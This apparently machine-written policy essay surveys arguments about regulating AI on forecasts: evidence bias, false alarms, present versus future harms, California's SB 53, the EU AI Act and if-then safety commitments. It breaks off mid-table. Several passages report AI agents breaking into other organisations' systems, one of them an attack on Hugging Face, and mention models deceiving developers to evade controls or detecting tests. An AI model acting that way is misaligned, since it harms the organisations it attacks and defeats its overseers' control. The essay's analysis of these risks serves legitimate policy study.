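Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers. Such limits are hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and they make many people depend on a handful of models, so one flaw can affect all of them. Controls on a model may also be in the wrong place. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but a filter at the receiving end can also check the sender and the links. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

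They do not want governments to ignore present harms. A legal review in Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against misinformation, deepfakes or labour displacement from current or near-future AI.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make it a normal technology, continuous with earlier inventions. We would also expect a slow start if companies took years to adopt systems that later became very dangerous.

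The disagreement has practical consequences for the fourth group of measures, which includes open release. If AI is a normal technology, open release gives defenders good tools and weakens monopolies. But if a later openly released model turns out to be uncontrollable or to help people make a virus, nobody can recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of these measures would make a superintelligence harder to control, so their policy also depends on a forecast that such a system is unlikely to arrive soon.

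Even the first three groups depend partly on forecasts. A government cannot strengthen everything, so it has to guess whether to spend more on hospital computers, vaccine factories or retraining. But a wrong guess usually does less harm than a wrong ban, since most of these defences are useful even if the forecast is wrong.

### Who produces the evidence?

A government that waits for evidence before acting depends on whoever collects it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence about AI is biased, and that a strict demand for proof would make the biases worse.

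Companies control much of what outsiders can learn. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise firms to be careful about writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that investigates thoroughly may therefore create more evidence against itself than a competitor that investigates less.

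Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model openly insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, which takes much more work to detect. Unprecedented accidents also can't be observed before they happen. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth mission, after nine successful ones had encouraged engineers to discount safety warnings.

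Casper and colleagues also compare AI companies with the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Tobacco firms spent years paying for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, then used that doubt to argue for delay. Other industries used similar tactics over acid rain and climate change.

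The comparison with tobacco shows that a firm can keep demanding proof after a reasonable person would be convinced, but it does not follow that a government should act on a harm nobody has yet seen. By 1965 researchers had published large studies of smokers who had died of lung cancer, so the industry was denying a harm that had already been observed. A company's support for a rule is also poor evidence of whether the rule is good, because companies can demand evidence to escape regulation, as Casper and colleagues fear, or welcome regulation to escape competition, as Cochrane fears.

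Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* regulation governs how developers do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because that is how a government obtains better evidence.

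They list fifteen such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks and let independent experts do the same, report serious incidents, and describe how they could shut a system down. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see an edited version. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had enacted fourteen of the measures at least in part, while the United Kingdom had only one, an institute to study AI risks.

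Opponents fear that such rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence is supposed to inform their decisions. They concede that the rules can burden developers, but argue that the burden is generally far lighter than that of substantive regulation, and that many requirements may be trivial for developers who already plan similar steps. A small firm without such plans might have to hire people to meet the requirements, which is Cochrane's objection. A threshold based on the cost of training a model would exempt most small firms, though training cost is an imperfect indicator of danger.

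### Evidence without a victim

After the governor of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts as evidence modelling, simulations, comparisons with historical cases and *adversarial testing* (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), as well as records of past damage. It argues that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

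Bommasani and colleagues give three main historical cases. The internet's early design choices persisted even after people discovered their risks. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which left consumers less able to make informed choices. Oil companies' own documents described the risks of climate change, which shows that models can provide useful evidence early and that outsiders need to be able to check them. The researchers add that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

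The nuclear weapon example is persuasive because physicists had a tested theory of what the weapon would do. Evidence about AI varies much more. When a model gives a tester accurate laboratory instructions, the test measures almost the same thing as the danger. A simulation of how AI agents might take over a government would depend mostly on its designers' assumptions. Accepting simulation as evidence therefore does not settle how much weight a particular simulation deserves, and Bommasani and colleagues have no scale for that. They do recommend that policymakers concentrate on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

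In July 2025, several of the same researchers published a fuller plan for policy that produces evidence:

| Measure | What people would learn |
|---|---|
| Testing before release, by the developer and by outsiders who disclose who paid them and how much access they had | What a model can do, and how much risk it adds |
| Publication of safety practices and test results | How each company tries to limit harm |
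| Reports of harmful incidents after release | Which harms occur in ordinary use |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith | Faults that a company's own tests miss |

The last measure is necessary because researchers who test whether a model will help a criminal usually have to try to get past its safeguards. That breaks most companies' terms of service, so they may lose access or face legal action. The plan also includes stronger defences outside the AI industry, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials. Finally, it includes if-then commitments, which people can agree on even if they disagree about when, or whether, the evidence will arrive.

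Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article by many of these researchers for being too vague to use and because five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to industry. The later plan names specific measures and lists commercial ties. Narayanan helped to write it, which suggests that people who distrust forecasts and people who fear waiting can agree on much. They still disagree about what to do when the evidence is not yet available. Incident reports are written after the damage, so they are most useful for harms that start small and recur.

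### Forecasts that start from existing systems

*Anticipatory ethics* tries to identify a technology's ethical problems before they arise. Some of its defenders use a *technological horizon*, the range of possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. On this view, forecasts may guide action only if they fall within the horizon, because those beyond it are too speculative.

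Applying this test means asking what particular hazards a plausible extension of today's systems would create in today's economy, without trying to predict the future as a whole. For example, suppose AI agents become good at shopping, booking and negotiating for their users. A few large platform companies already control much of the software people use, so they would probably run many of the agents and gain more power over their customers. Policymakers can reach this conclusion without estimating when such agents will arrive or how likely they are. The conclusion is also specific enough to act on, for instance by making it easy for users to change agents.

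Early research on biased algorithms may be a case where anticipating harms helped. Researchers warned that software used to make decisions about people could discriminate against minorities, and they developed ways to detect the problem. The harm so far seems smaller than many of them feared. The warnings may have reduced it, but it is hard to know how much harm there would have been without them.

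The test excludes forecasts that depend on an imaginary machine with unlimited powers. It does less to settle the argument about transformative AI, because people disagree about where the horizon lies. Those who expect such AI to resemble today's models and come from today's companies will place it within the horizon, while those who think it would require a new kind of system, or would overturn the institutions on which the forecast depends, will place it beyond. Both groups can apply the test honestly and still disagree about whether policy should address loss of control.

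### How often have warnings been wrong?

Cochrane sees a pattern of scares in which experts announce a new danger every few years and ask for money and regulation. One of his examples is the "population bomb", the title of a 1968 book in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Harvests grew faster than Ehrlich expected, and famine on that scale did not come. But many governments shared his fear, and in 1976 and 1977 India sterilised several million people, many of them under pressure. India had other motives too, but the case is a warning that action against a forecast harm can itself do terrible harm.

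Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the general complaint in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency volume about ignored warnings. They searched the literature for cases described as false alarms and found 88. For each case, they checked whether a government had regulated as a precaution and whether later evidence had shown the regulation to be unnecessary.

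Only four cases passed both tests: an expected swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a fungal disease of maize. In the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, no regulation had followed the alarm, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms, and that fear of them is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

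At least one of the four false alarms led to harm. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu before it stopped the programme. The epidemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis.

Hansen and Tickner's count is good evidence that critics are often too quick to allege a false alarm, but it doesn't give an error rate for warnings. They started from published complaints, so 4 out of 88 is the share of *alleged* false alarms that they confirmed, and nobody knows how many warnings regulators acted on altogether. Their study doesn't count a rule against a real but tiny risk as a false alarm, even if the rule costs far more than it saves. Such lists also leave out medicines and crops that companies abandoned because of a rule. The agency's two volumes consist mostly of missed harms because the editors set out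 to learn from them, so comparing their number with four false alarms cannot show which mistake is more common.

Many of those missed harms were also observed long before anyone acted. British factory inspectors reported damage from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. Such cases are a strong argument for acting on early and incomplete observations, but a much weaker one for acting before any harm has been observed.

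The ozone layer is a better example of acting on a forecast alone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A government that waited for observed damage would have allowed the sprays for those seven years, and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

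Ehrlich and the two chemists both predicted a global disaster, but chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory, and manufacturers could replace most spray cans cheaply. Ehrlich had to predict how farmers would respond to hunger, and some governments took irreversible measures in response. Forecasts about AI include both types. A laboratory can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but not how it will affect employment.

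### When the danger is growing

Even a long record of false alarms may be weak evidence against a danger that increases over time. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) with the example of a patient who keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug. The doctor warns each time that the new dose might be unsafe, and nothing happens. The patient concludes that the doctor is always wrong, takes a still larger dose and dies. The earlier warnings were reasonable because nobody knew which dose would be dangerous, and the safe doses showed only that it was higher.

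Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes dangerous, and a 5% chance that danger begins at each of ten successive levels of capability. If the first six levels prove safe, 70% of the original probability remains. The chance that AI is never dangerous has risen from 50% to 71% (0.5/0.7), which supports the sceptics. But the chance that danger begins at the next level has also risen, from 5% to about 7% (0.05/0.7). In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, quiet years reduce the risk in the following year, because the hidden danger is equally likely to become apparent in any year.

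In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 could write a plausible news story, but it could not break into another company's computers, which OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Its safe release is therefore weak evidence that later models are safe to release.

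A bad forecaster can also use Alexander's argument, always saying that the danger lies one step further on. Ehrlich's defenders could have said so every decade. A doctor can answer this charge by explaining how the drug damages the liver and which blood test would show it. Someone who warns about AI can do the same by saying beforehand which capability would make the harm possible, what signs should appear first, and which result would lower their estimate.

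## Does attention to future harms come at the expense of present ones?

Even an accurate forecast could do damage if it drew attention, money or laws away from people AI already harms. This objection became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who did not welcome the citation.

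In their reply, published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already happening. They said that companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build their products, that synthetic media are spreading, and that power is becoming concentrated among a few people. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides who is responsible, because companies, unlike the machines they build, can be held to account. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

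*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, explains why companies might prefer to discuss extinction rather than present harms. Warning about extinction does not hurt their profits if AI stays under control, and if everyone dies, profits will no longer matter. By contrast, a job applicant rejected by a biased program may be able to sue this year.

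Loi and colleagues also object to how *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, weighs harms. They argue that it lets even a 1% chance of a disaster affecting almost endless future generations outweigh any harm to living people, including violations of their human rights. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, adds that longtermists use a discount rate of zero and pursue survival as their only goal. It argues that they therefore overlook what AI could do for people today, such as monitoring infectious diseases or cutting carbon emissions.

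These criticisms are strongest against arguments that rest on the far future, and many people's arguments do not. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. The weak point in this calculation is the 1%, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave. CEPS also counts uncertainty as part of the discount rate, although longtermists can account for it separately.

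The objection depends on whether concern about future harms takes something away from people harmed now. It could do so in three ways. The public may have only limited concern to spare, governments and foundations have limited money and time, and a measure against a future harm may make a present one worse. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

### Do frightening headlines change what people worry about?

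Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

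Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe did make people more worried about catastrophe, raising the capability rating by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms was less consistent:

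| Experiment | Participants | Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | AI seemed more capable of causing them (up 0.18 on a five-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Their impact seemed smaller (down 0.42 on a ten-point scale) and their likelihood greater (up 0.36), but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests |
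| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | No significant change on any measure after the same correction |

Only the fall in perceived impact in May fits the objection, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce it, and its participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage, since participants read five headlines once. They also rated each harm separately, so they did not have to choose between harms as a minister with time for only one AI bill would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding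 and regulatory attention.

### Money and legislative time

Even when a budget is limited, warnings about future AI harms can increase funding for work on present ones, if they bring in more new money than is spent on the future harms. Suppose a foundation spends 100 on present AI harms. After warnings of catastrophe, it raises its AI budget to 130 and spends 50 of that on future risks, leaving 80 for work on present harms, 20 less than before. If the warnings had led it to raise the budget to 160 and it still spent 50 on future risks, work on present harms would get 110. There is very little research on which of these has happened.

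Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Groups that work on present harms receive much smaller grants, but these continued after the 2023 letter. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, which raised its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms. These figures don't establish how funders would otherwise have spent their money. A donor who fears extinction might have spent the $336 million on preventing pandemics rather than on studying biased software.

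The evidence on legislation is also thin. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that politicians had turned from present risks to future ones. They note that in California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. The examples count against a strong version of that argument, but there are few of them, and one of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the disputed letter.

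Other examples support the objectors. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than the loss of local habitats. That reply is less convincing for the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition dropped bias, privacy and other subjects, though readers can still find research on them elsewhere.

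The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes the opposite complaint in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). He argues that large-scale risks, which he calls "black swans" after the term for extreme events that are hard to predict, are neglected. Developers have little reason to prevent them because they do not bear the costs of damage spread across a whole society. Lawmakers overlook them too. Kolt found that drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated AI mainly as a product safety issue, with a focus on protecting individual consumers. Malicious use appeared in only two of the Act's 85 operative provisions. The American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* was likewise written in terms of what "you" deserve and did little to protect institutions such as elections.

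Kolt's evidence about resources is less direct. He notes that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concern safety, but that figure compares safety with all other AI research, not with fairness or privacy specifically. The drafts of the AI Act that he criticised also lacked duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", but the final Act added them. Even so, he and Loi could both be right, because Loi and colleagues mostly describe private funding and Kolt describes legislation.

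His black swans also include manipulated elections and failures of critical infrastructure, which many critics of longtermism fear too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives another reason to doubt that people divide neatly into two camps. Each expert could choose three of 24 risks as their greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030. The top three all have present and future forms: weapons and cyberattacks (only 26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

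### Measures that help with both

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that legislators do not have to choose between addressing present and future harms. Their main example is *red teaming*, or adversarial testing, which can show whether a model produces abusive text, and also whether it reveals dangerous information or behaves oddly in unfamiliar situations. Liability encourages developers to test carefully, whatever kind of damage a model might cause. A government that screens models for discrimination before release will also have a way to stop a dangerous model.

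They also argue that the hardest political step is passing a first law, and that amending it later is easier. Fear of catastrophe can win over politicians who take little interest in privacy or discrimination. People who want regulation for different reasons may get none if they attack each other. Biden's executive order fits this account. It combined protections against bias with reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models, and supporters of both lost when President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

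An institution that handles both present and future harms still has to divide its time. If a testing team with 1,000 hours spends 900 on biology and hacking, it has 100 left for discrimination, which requires different experts. Tokson and colleagues show that one law can address both kinds of harm, but a regulator could still neglect present harms under it. To prevent that, legislators can require tests for both and publication of how much the regulator spends on each.

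### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) questions the division between present harms and existential risk. She distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

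She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made people unsure what to believe. Poorly secured household devices let criminals into larger networks, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust officials or the news refuse to cooperate with attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

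Kasirzadeh's five developments are not independent. For example, governments that increase surveillance provoke resistance, and respond to it with more surveillance. If each development had an even chance of occurring, the chance of all five occurring could therefore be much higher than the roughly 3% it would be if they were independent, though nobody has a sound way to calculate it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her point that a crisis can spread fast, but gives less support to her claim that the damage could be permanent, because most economies recovered and researchers in several countries worked together on vaccines. Her account is also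 a forecast, and no one has observed its last steps, just as no one has observed a takeover by a superintelligence.

Some objectors in the dispute about distraction argue that present harms can add to existential risk. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can then no longer deal with existential threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that today's systems could make other existential risks worse. If this is right, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to spend money on some present harms, but not all of them. A woman whose former partner circulates a fake intimate image of her has a claim to protection even if the image adds nothing to the risk of collapse.

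### Where the priorities conflict

Efforts to address present and future harms clearly conflict over openness. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors want the law to make companies disclose their training data and the designs of their models. Artists could then find out whether a company had used their work, and researchers could look for the sources of bias. Kolt is more worried that criminals will adapt powerful systems, so he suggests *structured access*, under which a developer limits how people may use, modify and copy a model. Publishing a model's design and training data in detail makes it easier to copy.

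A company could resolve part of this conflict by publishing a list of the works it used and showing the technical details only to a regulator and approved researchers. That would satisfy most artists but not independent researchers without approval, and the public would have to trust whoever grants the approval.

Concentration of power is harder to deal with. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks require central control, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks require many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She proposes combining the two. But if strict control of advanced AI leaves only a handful of approved developers, it strengthens the companies whose power Gebru and her co-authors count as a present harm. A government that believes the forecast may still license developers, but it should count their extra power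 as a harm of licensing and limit it, for example with price controls or a duty to serve competitors.

Conflicts also arise over ordinary spending. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, concede that someone worried about bias may want developers to remove abusive and prejudiced material from their training data, and that this might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. A developer can afford both that work and research on control if its safety budget is large enough. If a regulator requires only one, the other may not get done.

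## Which present measures have been taken on the strength of forecasts?

California passed the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI on its second attempt. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. But he would not accept a law that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He agreed that a forecast could justify a law without proof that anyone had been hurt, but he wanted a better forecast.

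He also disliked that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

### Disclosure in California and New York

According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom asked leading researchers for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Bommasani and colleagues delivered eight principles in June 2025. They acknowledged that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, and did not argue for or against any bill. They mainly recommended ways for the state to learn more, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

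The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators say "there is concern" that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They do not claim to know that a catastrophe is coming. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition sets no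 minimum probability. It excludes information that people could easily find without an AI model, so it concentrates on the risk that AI adds.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them, and then follow it.
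- With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.
- They must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use inside the company.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised. It dropped the board and SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company may now release a model that worries its own testers, as long as its framework allows this and the company describes the risk truthfully. Legislators also dropped compulsory audits. An earlier draft, summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required developers to undergo a yearly outside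 audit from 2030, once there were enough auditors.

The remaining requirements cost the companies they cover little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all the duties. The legislature can repeal the law, and from 2027 a state department must advise it every year on whether the definitions still fit the technology. Congress could also override the law, and in 2025 some politicians tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. A measure this light can be justified without a confident forecast, which may be why Newsom could sign it without the analysis he had asked for.

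The law's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most failures that do little harm, perhaps because the law was written with a forecast catastrophe in mind. This is a weakness, because legislators need reports of small failures as well as large ones to get better forecasts. Three of the four kinds of incident involve bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage, so only the fourth kind seems likely to cover it, and a lawyer could dispute even that.

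New York chose a similar approach in its RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the New York bill originally counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, a 5% chance of an epidemic would fall outside the definition, although it could well be a foreseeable and material risk under California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois legislators have also considered making developers publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits.

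### Duties set by computing power in Europe

*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, described the choice after the veto as between "an EU-style regime and doing essentially nothing", but SB 53 was neither. The European Union's AI Act goes further than SB 53 because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks as well as describe them.

The Act calls these risks *systemic*, meaning that they are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore covers both observed and forecast harms.

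The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test it, including adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

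A regulator can apply this rule without knowing what the model can do. In that respect, the rule resembles the presumption about cancer-causing chemicals that the US Supreme Court rejected in the benzene case. But European legislators wrote the AI rule into the statute themselves, and a developer can try to show that its model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk.

Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer can usually estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger over time. California's threshold is ten times as high as Europe's, yet if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, developers will pass it only about 20 months later. In a few years either threshold might include many ordinary models. It could also miss dangerous ones, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity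 As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The Commission can change Europe's threshold without a new Act, so it can correct either mistake sooner than California's legislature could.

### If-then commitments

A rule based on capability avoids some of these problems. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI policy researcher who later joined Anthropic, argued for such rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, quoted in Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws*, a developer whose model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it. If the capability never arrives, the developer pays for the tests but not for the safeguards.

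Anthropic had already adopted such commitments in September 2023, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company would test its models for dangerous capabilities, assign them to risk levels, and hold back any model that was too risky until it had suitable safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter "level 3" protections for the first time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that testers had found the model might help novices make biological weapons. That possibility was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

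In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified the model as Critical and decided to give only a small group of testers access to its full hacking capabilities.

The treatment threshold shows when "cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard, even though it sounds extremely cautious. If the net benefit of safeguards when they are needed is 19 times the harm they do when they are not, the threshold is 5%, so the company needs to be at least 95% sure that the capability is absent before it leaves them out. A test that fails to find the capability may not justify that much confidence, particularly if the model can tell that it is being tested. Customers bear part of the burden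 of this caution, including security staff who want the model to look for flaws in their own software.

A company can easily remove a model's safeguards if they prove unnecessary, but unfortunately it can drop its commitments just as easily. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define level 4, including its warning signs, before it reached level 3. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the company had set general capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning signs. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

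A larger change followed in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this condition is serious, because a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival takes its place. But the condition removes the commitment in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to take risks.

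SB 53 could make such promises harder to abandon. A developer must follow its published framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. But the blogger Zvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. The legal duty probably applies only to the compliance framework, so the company can still revise the more ambitious promises in its policy as it likes.

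### Laws with built-in triggers or expiry dates

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, thinks voluntary if-then commitments are inadequate because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide how much safety is enough. He wants legislators to write the conditions into law. A *trigger* would bring in a new rule when a measurement passes a set point, and a *sliding scale* would make a rule gradually stricter as models improve. The law could also set different rules for different outcomes. For example, if AI destroyed jobs, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would rise automatically, and if it created jobs, workers would get better sick leave and companies would get fewer subsidies.

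Legislators could vote without first deciding which forecast is right, and companies would know what rules to expect. Passing the law early would also shorten the delay once the trigger is reached.

Skladany's two kinds of trigger suit different harms. A trigger based on an observed effect, such as unemployment, works well when the government can repair much of the damage afterwards. A worker who gets extra benefits three months late has suffered, but the benefits still help. That kind of trigger would act too late in an epidemic, so a law about biological weapons needs the other kind, which responds to a model's capabilities before anyone uses them. Both kinds need a measurement that people trust. Economists already disagree about how much of the fall in young people's employment AI has caused, and an automatic tax rise would give each side a strong financial reason to keep arguing.

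An expiry date ends a measure unless legislators renew it. This suits a restriction based on an uncertain forecast, because its supporters must return with new evidence. American surveillance law suggests that this safeguard works, but slowly. In 2001 Congress gave the government the power to demand business records in terrorism investigations, and set most of it to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended the power repeatedly before letting it lapse in 2020, more than 18 years after creating it.

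### Pauses after incidents, and a delay without one

Delaying a model costs its developer far more than publishing a safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, mostly after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or tried to:

| Announced in 2026 | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
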